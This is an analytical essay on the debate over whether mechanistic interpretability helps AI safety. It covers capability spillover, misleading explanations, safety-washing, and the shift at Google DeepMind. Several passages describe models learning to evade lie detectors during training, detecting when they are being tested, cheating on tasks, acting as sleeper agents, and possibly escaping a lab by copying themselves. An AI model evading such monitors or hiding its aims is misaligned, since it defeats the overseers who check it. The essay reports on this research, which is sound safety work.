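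In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was more worried about the future. He supported the research and guessed that it was not yet close to insights that would matter for capabilities. But he expected it to start producing serious improvements to AI before researchers understood AI well enough to save anyone. If he is right, it takes less success for interpretability to do harm than to do good, as Segerie's argument requires. Soares wanted researchers across organisations to form a network, share results within it and promise not to use them to build stronger models. He added that secrecy about direct capabilities research was much more important.

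Bushnaq described how success in interpretability might be dangerous. He thought alignment would probably require enough understanding to write a program about as good as GPT-2 by hand, and he saw little sign that existing architectures were close to the best possible. Anyone who could write that program could presumably design better ones. This explains his secrecy in the debate with Segerie later that year.

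Others thought the downsides of secrecy were too great. Nanda told newcomers to stop worrying about it, since a first project without a mentor was unlikely to produce good research, let alone an accidental breakthrough. But he thought established researchers should ask whether a result would directly help someone working on capabilities. Casper pointed out that techniques for making networks more interpretable usually make them perform worse. He also thought it was often better not to do work that was too risky to publish.

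A commenter on Soares's post objected that people who favour secrecy imagine interpretability as one big insight. If it is more like a set of software tools, it will improve the way cars and guns did, through thousands of small changes by people who use it. The commenter would accept capabilities being six months further ahead after five years if it meant everyone could easily look inside their models. A second commenter gave a reason to expect interpretability to advance capabilities more in the future. Most advances had come from trying changes and keeping what worked, but this gets more expensive as models grow, so companies may turn to interpretability for ideas.

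### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

A wrong explanation can do harm without making any model more capable, because people may rely on it. Segerie, for example, spent five hours on the mathematics of induction heads and came away convinced that he understood far more than he did.

He cited saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determined a classifier's answer. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues tested these maps by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, which destroyed everything it had learned. Some maps still looked plausible. If a map barely changes when the weights are randomized, it can't be showing what the network learned.

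*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same criticism to much of the field. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise will produce about 50 positive results.

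The equivalent experiment used a version of BERT with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe could predict a review's sentiment from the activations better than chance. A standard correction for the number of tests removes most such correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because a network with random weights still passes on information about the words it receives. A probe can use the difference between "wonderful" and "dreadful" even though the network has learned nothing about either word. Its success shows that this information is present in the activations, but not that the network computes sentiment.

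*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites similar results for newer methods. SAEs find features that look interpretable in randomly initialised language models, and circuit-finding techniques can produce explanations of random networks. The deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well, partly because networks contain backup routes like those Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. The paper proposes repeating the whole analysis on a comparable network with random weights and believing only the results that are clearly stronger in the trained one. For probes, this eliminates some false discoveries and makes many of the remaining effects much smaller.

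Some of the better experiments already include similar controls, such as the random features in Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The problem also occurs outside interpretability, since a model's written reasoning often misrepresents how the model reached its answer. But the results count against trusting an explanation because it looks right, and researchers label many SAE features on that basis.

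False confidence causes harm only if somebody drops a better safeguard because of it. Take the earlier example of a behavioural test that misses one dangerous model in ten and a probe that misses half. A developer so impressed by the probe that they stop running the test will miss five times as many dangerous models as if nobody had invented the probe. There is plenty of evidence that interpretability methods can mislead researchers, but no documented case of a developer dropping a better safeguard as a result.

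### Does the research make companies look safe?

Segerie suspected that part of safety research exists to make the work of building stronger models look legitimate. He called this safety-washing and said it was not entirely specific to interpretability. For evidence he quoted one person's informed opinion that a substantial fraction of people in alignment research were mainly trying to make the field seem respectable, but nobody has measured that fraction.

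*A rocket interpretability analogy* offers the related theory that interpretability may attract money because companies can profit from it, much as the American space programme received so much money partly because rockets were useful for missiles. In the comments, one person described safety work at AI companies as a possible political ploy to attract talent and look responsible to regulators. Another suspected that companies like interpretability because it trains people who can later move to commercial work. A third thought that less than half of the alignment research at companies concerned about AI takeover was funded for its commercial value, but gave no figures. A simpler explanation offered was that people enjoy interpretability projects because they are well defined and give quick feedback.

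None of this shows what the companies intend. Internal budgets, or a record of releases that a company delayed because of its interpretability team's findings, would be much better evidence. Some of what the companies publish makes them look worse. Google DeepMind reported that its SAEs had performed worse than a simple probe, and Anthropic reported that its model had recognised most of its safety tests as tests. But candour can also improve a company's reputation, so these reports don't rule out Segerie's suspicion.

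Segerie's broader complaint is about the story that people must build powerful AI and then align it, and it doesn't assume that anyone is acting in bad faith. Amodei tells a version of that story when he compares AI to a bus that people can steer but not stop. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected strongly to this part of Segerie's post. He rejected arguments that people should avoid useful work because it may encourage others to do something bad. He allowed that such arguments could sometimes be correct in theory, but said that in practice "perfect is often the enemy of the good". He also thought that people would make AI safe by design, which Segerie said he wanted, by understanding neural networks.

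Ngo's reply works well against the complaint that interpretability makes AI development easier to defend, because nearly any safety measure, including seat belts, does the same for a dangerous activity. It works less well against direct spillover, where the research itself supplies the dangerous knowledge, whether or not it encourages anyone. Segerie answered that people still had to weigh the benefits against the harms.

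### Training a model against the tool

The remaining harm, which Yudkowsky warned about, is that a model trained against an interpretability tool may learn to evade it. Suppose a model gains one point for deceiving someone and loses two if the tool detects the lie. If the tool catches 90 per cent of lies, the average penalty is 1.8 points, more than the model gains by lying. But if the model finds a kind of lie during training that the tool catches only 40 per cent of the time, the average penalty falls to 0.8 points, less than the gain.

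In recent experiments, some models became more honest when researchers trained them against lie detectors that read activations, while others kept lying in ways the detectors missed. Honesty was more likely when the detector caught most lies and when training kept the model close to its original behaviour. Steering a model during training can also backfire, as it did in one experiment on emergent misalignment.

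Hobbhahn and Chan compared training against a detector to leaking an exam, because a clean result afterward is no longer much evidence. They recommended holding some safety tests in reserve. Nanda was more willing to experiment. He thought that combining interpretability with training from human feedback would probably improve both capabilities and alignment, and that researchers should find out whether it only made failures harder to see. This harm is the easiest of the four to avoid, because a developer can audit with a detector without training on it. It becomes more likely if companies succeed in selling interpretability as a way to design models.

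### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah replied that two of Segerie's objections, dual use (the risk of also helping people build more capable systems) and evasion, seem to apply to any technique for building aligned models. He could not see what other alignment work Segerie would have Shah's team do instead, and suggested retitling the post something like "against almost every theory of impact of alignment".

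The history of alignment research supports him on dual use. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began largely as safety research, and Casper wrote in 2023 that it was "currently changing the world". It made chatbots far more useful, a much larger spillover than any traced to induction heads. Models can also learn to evade safety methods other than interpretability, as Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning showed. A model trained on people's ratings can likewise learn to please them instead of helping them.

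Segerie largely accepted the description of his views. He told Shah that he thought most alignment work mattered less than governance, and that he had chosen interpretability as a comparatively narrow target for practising his writing. He wanted a pause in AI development only as a secondary goal, if alignment made no significant progress. He had also written in his post that some of the harms were not specific to interpretability, though he thought they applied to it particularly well.

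Shah's argument means that someone who rejects interpretability because of these harms needs a further reason, such as a smaller spillover, to prefer another alignment technique. Adversarial training, which Segerie liked, also makes products more reliable and can teach a model to pass the tests it has seen. The argument doesn't show that interpretability is harmless, since two kinds of research can share a fault. The techniques differ in how much of this harm they do, and Shah's reply does not compare them.

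### An illustrative calculation

Shovelain and Mckernon treat interpretability as a trade-off between the safety it adds and the capabilities it advances. To see how this might work, suppose that the risk of catastrophe from AI is 10 per cent without interpretability research. Suppose also that each month by which the research speeds up AI adds 0.1 percentage points, because people have less time to prepare, and that its safety benefits then remove a share *s* of the total. If it speeds AI up by *t* months, the risk in per cent is

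*(10 + 0.1 t)(1 − s)*.

All of these numbers are invented, and only the pattern is of interest.

| Speed-up | Risk if *s* = 1% | Risk if *s* = 5% | Risk if *s* = 10% | *s* needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10.0% | 9.6% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 6 months | 10.5% | 10.1% | 9.5% | 5.7% |
| 12 months | 11.1% | 10.6% | 10.1% | 10.7% |

On these assumptions, the commenter who would accept a six-month speed-up in return for widely available tools is right if the tools remove at least 5.7 per cent of the risk. A 1 per cent chance of speeding AI up by two years is equivalent to an average speed-up of about a week, and the research would have to remove only about 0.24 per cent of the risk to make up for it.

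The answer is much more sensitive to how much risk each lost month adds. Segerie wanted to wait a couple of decades before reconsidering whether to build such systems, so he might put that figure at 0.5 points instead of 0.1. A six-month speed-up would then raise the risk to 13 per cent, and interpretability would have to remove 23 per cent of it to offset the increase. Keeping results private would reduce *t*, but it would also reduce *s* if the tools improve mainly because many people use them.

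## How much effort should go to research whose uses cannot yet be named?

In the most upvoted reply to *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Ngo argued that the benefits of new science are usually hard to weigh against its harms, because big breakthroughs open up uses that are hard to imagine beforehand. Nobody could have listed the applications of electricity before anyone knew what it was, and Galileo would have had trouble justifying astronomy by its practical value. Ngo therefore thought a theory of impact was the wrong thing to ask for. He considered interpretability the clear best bet for a more principled understanding of how deep learning works, and thought this was enough to recommend it.

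### Backwards from a goal, forwards from a problem

Ngo saw the post as an example of how people who work on alignment commonly plan backwards. They start from the outcome they want and work back through the steps it would require until they reach one they can take today. Someone who wants to prevent deceptive alignment might reason that developers must detect it, that this requires a tool for recognising deceptive thoughts, and that somebody should start building the tool. Planning forwards means starting from a problem researchers can already make progress on and seeing where the results lead. Segerie remarked that researchers first studied induction heads because they were easy to study, which is typical of planning forwards.

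Ngo thought that alignment researchers did too little of this and that most machine-learning researchers did too little of the opposite. A backward plan can get stuck at a step that nobody knows how to take, such as recognising a deceptive thought, while a forward plan can succeed at every step without leading to anything useful. Segerie feared that interpretability was making progress of this second kind. He complained that the field relied on lucky discoveries, and that Olah's note about the field's future ended by praising beauty.

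Segerie had already heard the comparison with astronomy from friends who defended interpretability. He told Ngo that the argument was too general, because almost any field might turn out to have uses that nobody can foresee, including fields that Ngo would not recommend to someone worried about AI. He said people have to examine each research agenda and list its main difficulties in order to choose between them.

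Ngo replied that anyone hoping for a fundamental breakthrough should look for deep problems that show fascinating phenomena, especially where feedback from reality is rapid. He thought interpretability qualified, and that a stricter test would have ruled out almost all the great science of the past. Feedback in interpretability can be very fast. For example, a researcher who thinks a direction represents the Golden Gate Bridge can strengthen it and read what the model writes. But this only tests whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour, not whether it will help anyone stop a deceptive model. Research on making AI more capable also has deep problems, strange phenomena and fast feedback, so Ngo's criteria can identify promising science but can't establish that it is safe.

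Casper thought Ngo was defending the attractive general claim that understanding neural networks would be great, when the dispute was about whether existing research was producing understanding that would soon help with safety. Ngo answered that much of Segerie's post consisted of not seeing how something could work, and that nobody sees how until someone invents the technique. Casper said he hoped Ngo would be right, but that people had been expressing similar hopes for more than seven years and the successes did not match the effort. He doubted this would change Ngo's mind, because he assumed Ngo's view allowed for such a wait.

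Several years without a practical success should probably lower confidence somewhat that a field will pay off. Suppose that a field which will eventually pay off has a 10 per cent chance of a major practical success each year, and that a dead end never has one. Someone who started with even odds should, after seven years without a success, put the chance that the field will pay off at 0.9⁷ / (1 + 0.9⁷), or about 32 per cent. If a field that will pay off succeeds only once in fifty years on average, the chance falls only to 46 per cent. Casper's observation is then weak evidence, but defenders who expect such long waits should say how many years without a success would persuade them to stop, which Ngo did not do.

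Another commenter preferred to compare interpretability with mechanical engineering, because the James Webb Space Telescope depended partly on the work of watchmakers, gunsmiths and opticians who did not care about astronomy. Another pointed out that physicists may fail to find a satisfactory theory of superconductors, and that even with one, designing a superconductor that is easy to mass-produce would be a separate problem. A third, Remmelt, compared experiments on controlling very advanced AI to medieval attempts to build perpetual motion machines, which sound theory eventually showed to be impossible. Ngo thought this degree of pessimism was wildly miscalibrated. Steel also came up, because people made it successfully long before they could explain it. History doesn't settle much here, since every position has an example to support it. It would help to know what proportion of curiosity-driven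 fields proved useful, but nobody in the debate tried to estimate it.

### Is interpretability the best route to understanding?

A more awkward objection for Ngo came from interstice, who thought researchers seeking a principled understanding of deep learning should try to develop a theory directly and use interpretability to find where it fails. If the neural tangent kernel, the theory that failed on Othello, explained 80 per cent of a model's behaviour, researchers could look inside the model for the causes of the other 20 per cent. Without a theory, they collect interesting findings but can't tell which are surprising.

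Ngo doubted that this was more direct. A theory of deep learning has to connect neural networks to the real world, and he thought that purely mathematical accounts did this badly. Statistical learning theory, an older account of how programs learn from examples, had even hindered predictions of deep networks' success. He preferred work by Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, who tie that success to properties of the world such as symmetry and locality. He asked whether the neural tangent kernel had ever explained why language models can do one practical task and not another. In reply, interstice conceded that it had not, but said that most interpretability research had not either. Nobody had yet tried the obvious calculation with the kernel, so interstice considered the theory the more neglected subject.

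This exchange weakens Ngo's argument more than Casper's complaint does, because someone can accept that understanding has unforeseeable uses and still think that a different kind of research would produce more understanding. But theorists need facts to explain, and interpretability research has found several that most theories had not predicted, including that Othello-GPT tracks the state of the board.

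### New tools

Rohin Shah took a position between Ngo's and Segerie's in another comment on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. Speaking for himself and not for Google DeepMind, he described its interpretability work as mainly "a bet on creating new affordances", meaning new things that people can do with a model, which other alignment methods could then build on. One such method is debate, in which AI systems criticise each other's arguments. If a tool could verify what a model was thinking about, the debaters could also criticise each other's internal reasoning. Shah admitted that it was unclear how much this would add to ordinary cross-examination. A tool might also find the consideration that a model's answer depends on, so that testers could look for situations where the model gets that consideration wrong. After a serious incident, investigators could use interpretability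 to find out whether the model had been deceptive or had just lacked a relevant fact.

Shah's example of an existing tool came from Redwood Research, where a team tried to build a classifier that would never miss a description of someone being injured. To find its mistakes, people rewrote passages until the classifier failed to notice the injury. A simple tool helped them by highlighting the parts of the text with the highest values of

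*‖∂f/∂eᵢ‖*,

where *f* is the classifier's output and *eᵢ* is the list of numbers representing word fragment *i*. A high value means that a small change to that fragment would strongly affect the output. Redwood then trained the classifier on the passages that had fooled it. On ordinary test passages, the share of injuries it missed fell from 2.5 per cent to 0.003 per cent. But people with the tool could still fool it. They needed 26 minutes per example instead of 13, when the researchers had hoped to slow them down by many orders of magnitude.

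Segerie considered this a mostly negative result and the tool quite underwhelming as interpretability. Both judgements are fair, but the tool helped people who had no complete explanation of the classifier. Shah hoped that more detailed research would lead to much more helpful and reliable tools.

He did not try to work out which tools these would be, since he thought it would be very difficult to predict what several more years of research might make possible. He planned to keep extending what interpretability could do and watch for uses. He was also keen to try it on practical problems, even where another method might work better, because people who don't really understand a model will fail at them. Some colleagues disagreed, arguing that the best work on a practical problem might not address basic obstacles like superposition. Unlike Ngo, Shah said that he would not be doing basic interpretability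 research if his goal were a principled understanding of deep learning.

Shah's position is easier to test than Ngo's, because people can check whether anyone uses the tools. The best example of such use so far is probably the vector that Anthropic used to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of being tested. Nanda's list does not include this way of making behavioural evaluations more reliable, and Segerie did not anticipate it. The example supports Shah's expectation that some uses would appear only once the tools existed. It gives less support to elaborate research, because making the vector took only one pair of prompts.

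### The burden of proof

If Vaintrob was right that one realistic story is enough to refute a sweeping claim, defenders don't have to show that the story is likely, or answer every question about futures in which it is false.

The logic is sound, but it supports only a modest conclusion. Vaintrob concluded that *some* fundamental interpretability research is needed, and Segerie had already said that there should be a non-zero number of researchers. Deciding where the next researcher should go requires a comparison. Anyone who wants that researcher for their own field has to weigh a story with a 10 per cent chance of coming true against the stories people can tell about other work.

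Vaintrob said he was not making the strongest case for interpretability, which would cover many possible routes to safety and put more weight on uncertainty, including the chance that better understanding leads to unexpected kinds of tools. He compared the field to physics in the early twentieth century, when researchers were finding many new ways to probe atoms but didn't know which results were fundamental. He disagreed with sceptics who place it at the stage of Galileo with a primitive telescope. In his view, even somewhat arbitrary ways of taking a system apart tend to lead to the right insights eventually, though he accepted that the field might still be on the wrong track.

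Potts came to a similar view after watching fashions change in his own field. People once mocked neural networks as a dead end and treated language generation as a niche topic, and reinforcement learning was deeply unfashionable until 2022. This made him wary of dismissing whole areas, and he recommends judging interpretability claim by claim. He tells discouraged researchers that number theory also seemed irrelevant until modern encryption, and theoretical physics until the atomic bomb.

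His list is weak because it includes only fields that became important, and nobody remembers most of the others. The atomic bomb is also a strange example to reassure people with, since it shows that an unforeseen use can be terrible. If we can't predict the benefits of interpretability, we can't predict all of its harms either. Potts has a better answer to people who say that AI is a branch of engineering and doesn't need theory. He compares them to epidemiologists who say they don't need genetics.

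Potts also described how he would divide his effort if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks. In the near term, he would rely on a massive amount of adversarial testing by large teams of people and AI systems. He would also make a serious long-term investment in interpretability, partly to support those tests and partly to prepare for when they started to fail. He published this in August 2025, and Anthropic had this problem with its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year. His argument for research with distant benefits is more useful than the history of electricity because he identified the need in advance, even if he left the method open.

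### Should research pay off within ten years?

The argument resumed in December 2025, after Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up on complete reverse engineering. The team wanted its work to pay off within about ten years, partly because its members thought powerful general AI might arrive in two to five years and particularly valued work that would be ready in time. But they said they would want regular feedback even if such AI were 20 years away, because most long-term progress consists of shorter steps, which researchers take faster when they can tell whether they are succeeding. They wrote that basic science without clear milestones "feels like fumbling in the dark", and they check their own progress on proxy tasks.

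The team still allows research driven by curiosity. Its members aim to find out within about two weeks whether an exploratory idea is working, and they advise researchers who want longer to extend the limit only once. They disagree about how much undirected research the field should do, but agree that it should do some. They expect researchers to do too much of it because many find it the most appealing kind.

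Ngo's objection had hardly changed since 2023. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin, before working out their theories, trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world and considering only plans that would work within ten years. This is a good argument against expecting great discoveries on a schedule, but alignment researchers may face a deadline that Newton and Darwin did not.

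Suppose that research towards a breakthrough would take 15 years and have a one in four chance of success, and that the breakthrough would reduce the risk from AI ten times as much as a modest tool. If there is a 20 per cent chance that dangerous AI takes longer than 15 years to arrive, the research is worth 10 × 0.25 × 0.2, or half as much as a modest tool that is certain to work. If that chance is 40 per cent, the two are worth the same. People who agree about how science works can therefore disagree about what to fund if they expect dangerous AI at different times.

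Ngo also complained that much of the AI safety community was no longer trying to solve alignment. Shah objected that most progress in the world comes from modest improvements, and that many people sincerely expect such improvements to reduce the risk. Ngo later said that he wanted science rather than engineering, meaning work that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and whose success people could recognise in advance. He thought that only two parts of AI safety were robustly good: mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations, which is the mathematical study of agents and their goals. He could not tell whether most of the rest, including almost all work on governance, was helping or hurting. Shah replied that any action can backfire, even a donation to a good charity, and that he expected the engineering work to reduce the risk substantially on average.

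Another commenter, who also worked mostly from curiosity, asked whether curiosity hadn't got humanity into this situation, since it drove most AI progress until recently. Ngo answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand thinking, and that with deep learning the field put this work on hold in favour of results that were easier to measure. He admitted that such explanations are easy to construct afterwards. If he is right, curiosity about how minds work is safer than curiosity about what a bigger model can do. But both kinds are common among people who study neural networks, and a finding can pass quickly from one group to the other, as the induction head did.

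In December 2025, Leo Gao defended the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, published the same month, offers a compromise. It agrees with Google DeepMind that researchers need to ground their work in a model's actual behaviour, but argues that both the pragmatic and the ambitious camps are missing something.

### Where do newcomers go?

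Even if some research without a definite use is worth doing, too many people could be doing it. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie argued that far too many newcomers had chosen interpretability. He cited the 14 of 16 final projects at ARENA that were about it, the popularity of interpretability hackathons, and his organisation's last three training camps, where all the students had started out interested in it. Interpretability places at SERI MATS, a research training programme, were among the hardest to get, and he said people who tried hard and failed often lost motivation. He thought many newcomers had a background in mathematics or machine learning and simply wanted to reuse it, as he once had.

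An organiser of ARENA objected strongly to the use of its figures. The final projects were meant to teach engineering skills and group work, not to turn participants into safety researchers, and at first the organisers had not even pushed for safety projects. Many participants chose interpretability because they had spent a lot of time around people doing interesting work in it. When the organisers asked how the programme had changed participants' views, some had become more positive about mechanistic interpretability and others less positive, while opinions of technical safety research in general had mostly improved. The organiser had since joined a research group led by Nanda and so was not neutral, but the objection is reasonable because practice projects are poor evidence of what people will do for the rest of their careers.

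A simple model gives a sense of how lopsided 14 to 2 would be as a division of real research. Suppose that each doubling of the projects in a field adds the same amount of value, so that *n* projects are worth *w* ln *n*, where *w* measures the field's importance. One more project is then worth about *w/n*, and the best division makes this equal in both fields:

*w₁ / n₁ = w₂ / n₂*.

By this standard, a 14-to-2 split is right only if interpretability is seven times as important as all the other topics together. Few of its defenders would claim that. Ngo himself wrote that, judging by Segerie's figures, people were probably giving interpretability too much weight.

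The model treats researchers as interchangeable, but Gao had argued that they are not. Suppose someone would be three times as productive in interpretability as in any other field, and the two fields they are choosing between are equally important. If interpretability has 14 projects and the other field has 2, they should still switch, because one more project is worth seven times as much in the smaller field. If the split is 11 to 5, they should stay. So differences in talent justify some imbalance, but probably not the one at ARENA. Gao did not want people to choose problems just because they were easy, and suggested making the important ones easier to get excited about.

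One commenter thought interpretability was almost the only subject on which junior researchers could be productive. Segerie disagreed. He had seen many be unproductive at it, and said that writing code is not the same as making progress. SERI MATS also offered about a dozen other subjects.

Ngo questioned the choice between interpretability and conceptual research that Segerie and Gao had discussed. He expected the best conceptual work to happen in close contact with experiments, and thought almost all attempts with neither experiments nor proofs were doomed. He asked for counterexamples and later noted that he had received many downvotes but no examples. The one exception he offered was threat modelling, the study of how AI could cause a catastrophe. If he is right about the rest, moving people from interpretability to pure theory could make both worse.

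Introducing his 2025 interview with Nanda, Wiblin said that mechanistic interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) put the pragmatic branch alone at the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers. Both can be true, because many people work on other branches or only part of the time. Neither estimate gives interpretability's share of all safety research, which is needed to judge whether Segerie's complaint still holds. When he reviewed his post around the end of 2024, he was happy that ARENA and other programmes had broadened what they taught, but he still wanted a more diverse mix.

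### The case for governance first

Segerie's main alternative was coordination, meaning agreements, regulation and a culture of caution that would slow AI development or leave it to very careful developers. He argued that even if researchers completely solved interpretability, people who misused AI or ignored the warnings would still endanger the world. He claimed that enough coordination would ensure humanity's survival, but that no amount of interpretability would. He acknowledged that a version of this argument applies to all technical alignment research.

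The claim about levels is plausible, since a world in which everybody refrained from building dangerous AI would be safe from it, however little anyone understood. But it doesn't show where one more person would do the most good. Suppose that coordination succeeds with probability *c*, that technical work would be enough without it with probability *s*, and that the two are independent. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then

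*c + s − cs*.

If both are at 20 per cent, an extra percentage point on either one adds 0.8 points to the total. The choice depends on how many points a person can add to each, and knowing that a safe level of coordination exists doesn't settle that. Segerie could reply that *s* can never rise very far, because careless developers won't use the tools. But coordination may also need better tools, because an agreement that lets only careful developers continue has to include some way for them to tell whether a model is safe.

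Segerie also told Shah that Google DeepMind seemed to have few positions for safety researchers but a lot of prestige, and should use those positions and that prestige for papers that help with coordination. Interpretability needs little computing power or prestige, he said, so people elsewhere could do it. This was reasonable in 2023, when most of the research used small public models. Since then, some of the most useful results have come from Anthropic's audits of its own models before release, which outsiders could not have done without the company's cooperation.

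He recommended that individuals do work such as benchmarks and public explanation, and suggested they ask themselves what Dan Hendrycks would do. He wrote that the YouTube channels of Rob Miles and AI Explained had plausibly reduced the risk from AI more than all interpretability research combined. He also quoted Ngo's career advice that someone with no background in AI governance could plausibly advance what is known about one of its topics within six months.

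Ngo complained that Segerie had asserted the value of these alternatives instead of arguing for it. He also thought most coordination research was shallow, in that it helps people act now but doesn't teach them how to do better in the long term. Segerie conceded that he had not made the positive case and hoped to do so in another post. He still thought too much AI safety money went to alignment and too little to governance. He said he would be happy to put more into alignment again once the world was safe from misuse and gross negligence.

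The concession matters because the objections about redundancy and opportunity cost both require comparing interpretability with other work. The post criticizes 20 reasons for doing interpretability in detail, but doesn't examine the reasons for making videos or writing benchmarks in a similar way. Those also depend on long chains of steps. A benchmark reduces risk only if it measures the right thing, regulators adopt it, and developers who fail it change their plans.

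The argument from unforeseeable uses does not favour interpretability here either. In the 2025 discussion, a commenter urged people not to dismiss a pause in AI development as unrealistic, because big political changes often seem impossible until they happen. Ngo agreed but thought the commenter hadn't gone far enough. He said that when the world is changing radically, people should try to design policies their past selves could not have conceived of.

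## What did each side concede?

By the end of 2024, Segerie had withdrawn much of what he had said about harm and some of what he had said about feasibility. A year later, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. They still disagree about what people who worry about AI should work on.

### Segerie grades his own post

LessWrong, the forum where much of this argument took place, reviews older posts every year. Segerie's critique became eligible at the end of 2024, and he reviewed it himself. He was still very happy to have written it, "even if some of the claims are now incorrect", and wanted everyone in interpretability to read it. He then rated how likely each of his claims was to have been right.

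| Claim from 2023 | Chance that it was right, according to Segerie |
|---|---|
| Whatever the purpose, it is probably better to do without interpretability | 30–70% |
| Interpretability is not a good predictor of future systems | Over 90% |
| Auditing for deception is out of reach | 30–70% |
| Nobody can feasibly list a model's features | 30–70% |
| Reverse engineering has no clear way forward | Over 90% |
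| Microscope AI is not promising | 70–90% |
| Interpretability gives a false sense of control | 70–90% |
| Successful interpretability could be harmful by helping capabilities | 10–30% |
| The world is too uncoordinated for public interpretability research | Under 10% |
| Newcomers should spread out over more subjects | Over 90% |
| Coordination matters more than interpretability | Over 90% |

His largest concession was on capabilities spillover. In 2023 he had argued that useful interpretability results would be too dangerous to publish. He now thought that SAEs, if they became useful, would probably not make AI much more capable, because it seemed easier to delete an ability with interpretability than to add one. This removes his old objection to powerful interpretability, though not his objection that weak interpretability is a waste. He still thought the research might lead to a new kind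 of AI that learns from much less data.

He did not withdraw the charge of false confidence, and quoted an example from Casper. After Anthropic's SAE results, a claim that interpretability would soon be solved went viral, and at least one policy memo seems to have called AI safety advocates silly on the grounds that it had already been solved. This is some evidence of harm outside the laboratory, but it does not show that any developer dropped a safeguard.

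Segerie wrote that he had been too confident in his claims about feasibility, and allowed that enumerative safety could be an endgame for the field. He still doubted that anyone could reduce a model to a fixed network of features, because some features probably extend over several layers and others may exist only while the model is processing a text. He also expected some features to be beyond human understanding, since language models predict text better than people do.

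He wanted to replace his claim about deception with the weaker claim that auditing for it is currently much simpler without interpretability. The best-known demonstrations of deceptive AI up to then had come from prompting and from studies of behaviour. In 2025, a commenter thought that even his statement that the field was nowhere near detecting deception was out of date. OpenAI researchers had compared GPT-4o with a version that had learned to cheat on its tasks. Both scored zero on the main test for misalignment, but an SAE feature for a "toxic persona" was more active in the cheating version. An auditor would want this kind of early warning, although the researchers already knew which model had learned to cheat.

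The grade for redundancy is harder to interpret. Segerie wrote that he could not name one mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods on a realistic task other than interpretability itself. Yet later in the review he mentioned Sieve, a company that claimed to have done this by using SAEs to control a model more precisely than prompting or fine-tuning could. Sieve's customer used prompts of more than 10,000 tokens, long enough for models to start ignoring their instructions. Segerie added that this might still be a toy example.

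He conceded more clearly on steering, saying he had been overconfident in 2023 when he suspected that steering vectors were just another form of prompting. Anthropic had also surprised him by showing that simple probes could catch "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a secret trigger appears. He wanted to know whether such probes would work on a model that nobody had trained to be harmful. The same question still applies to most tests that use planted flaws.

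Segerie also admitted that he had been dismissive of scientific understanding and should have been more charitable to its indirect benefits, a point Gao had pressed him on in 2023. Segerie still thought outreach was the best theory of impact, and said he "shamefully" scheduled interpretability early in his seminars because students found it more engaging than carefully prepared sessions on risk.

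None of this changed his priorities. He thought AI companies had reduced risk much more by publishing Responsible Scaling Policies than by doing interpretability. These policies describe the safeguards a company will adopt as its models become more dangerous. Benchmarks for dangerous capabilities had hardly existed when he recommended them, but by the end of 2024 they were a substantial field. He had also co-founded the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) to work on the kind of project he had recommended, so he was not a neutral judge of whether such projects were the better choice.

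He changed one of his recommendations. In 2023 he had advised against making AIs more dangerous to demonstrate the risks. He later accepted model organisms as useful, though perhaps only for another year or two, because a sufficiently capable one might escape the laboratory by copying itself.

These grades record what Segerie believed and do not test whether he was right. Another reviewer had valued the post as an opposing opinion when entering the field, but by 2025 disagreed with many of its claims and was no longer sure about recommending it. The reviewer still wanted more sceptical writing like it, because some core research in mechanistic interpretability is not peer reviewed.

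### Nanda sides with Ngo and Shah

Nanda also reviewed his list some time after Segerie criticised it. He thought some of the theories were much more important than others but didn't give up any of them. He acknowledged the extensive criticism and wrote that he largely agreed with the replies by Ngo and Shah.

He was less sure how much researchers should think about theories of impact from day to day, and went back and forth between doing that and "just trying to do good science". He preferred to keep several theories in mind rather than plan backwards from one fragile chain of steps. Having more than one theory gives less protection than it seems to, because several of them share the same weak steps.

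In 2023 Nanda could agree with both Ngo, who wanted understanding, and Shah, who wanted new tools, because both favoured basic research on how models work. By 2025 he had to choose, and his team chose practical results. The team thanked Shah for "being right about many of these points well before we were". Ngo objected to the team's reasoning.

### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in December 2025 that it had spent the past year moving from ambitious to pragmatic interpretability, in large part because it was disappointed with SAEs. The team had hoped that an SAE would turn any activation into something people could read, and had devoted much of 2024 to the idea.

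The team measured progress by how faithfully an SAE copied a model's activations while using few features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how to interpret them. A perfect copy would have been fantastic, but the team considered it highly unrealistic, and it was unclear what a smaller error would let a safety researcher do that was impossible before. In the first six months after Anthropic's initial SAE results, the team felt it had learned little about whether its original hope was justified. It learned much more from practical tests, such as comparing SAEs with ordinary probes on harmful requests.

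The errors also seemed to contain real information. Some of the features in larger SAEs represented concepts that smaller SAEs had left in the error, and the team saw no sign that the error was going away. Other obstacles had already appeared in the study of Mary and John, such as backup components that take over when researchers disable another. Newer models are even harder to interpret because their behaviour depends on long written reasoning, random choices between words, and outside tools.

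The team now thinks a network has some legible structure, which accounts for the main influences on its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. It believes its successes came from the legible part, and is comfortable with strategies that ignore the tail or limit its effects. This approach is a reasonable way to find out why a model did something, but it cannot show that a model has no hidden aim, because the aim might be in the tail.

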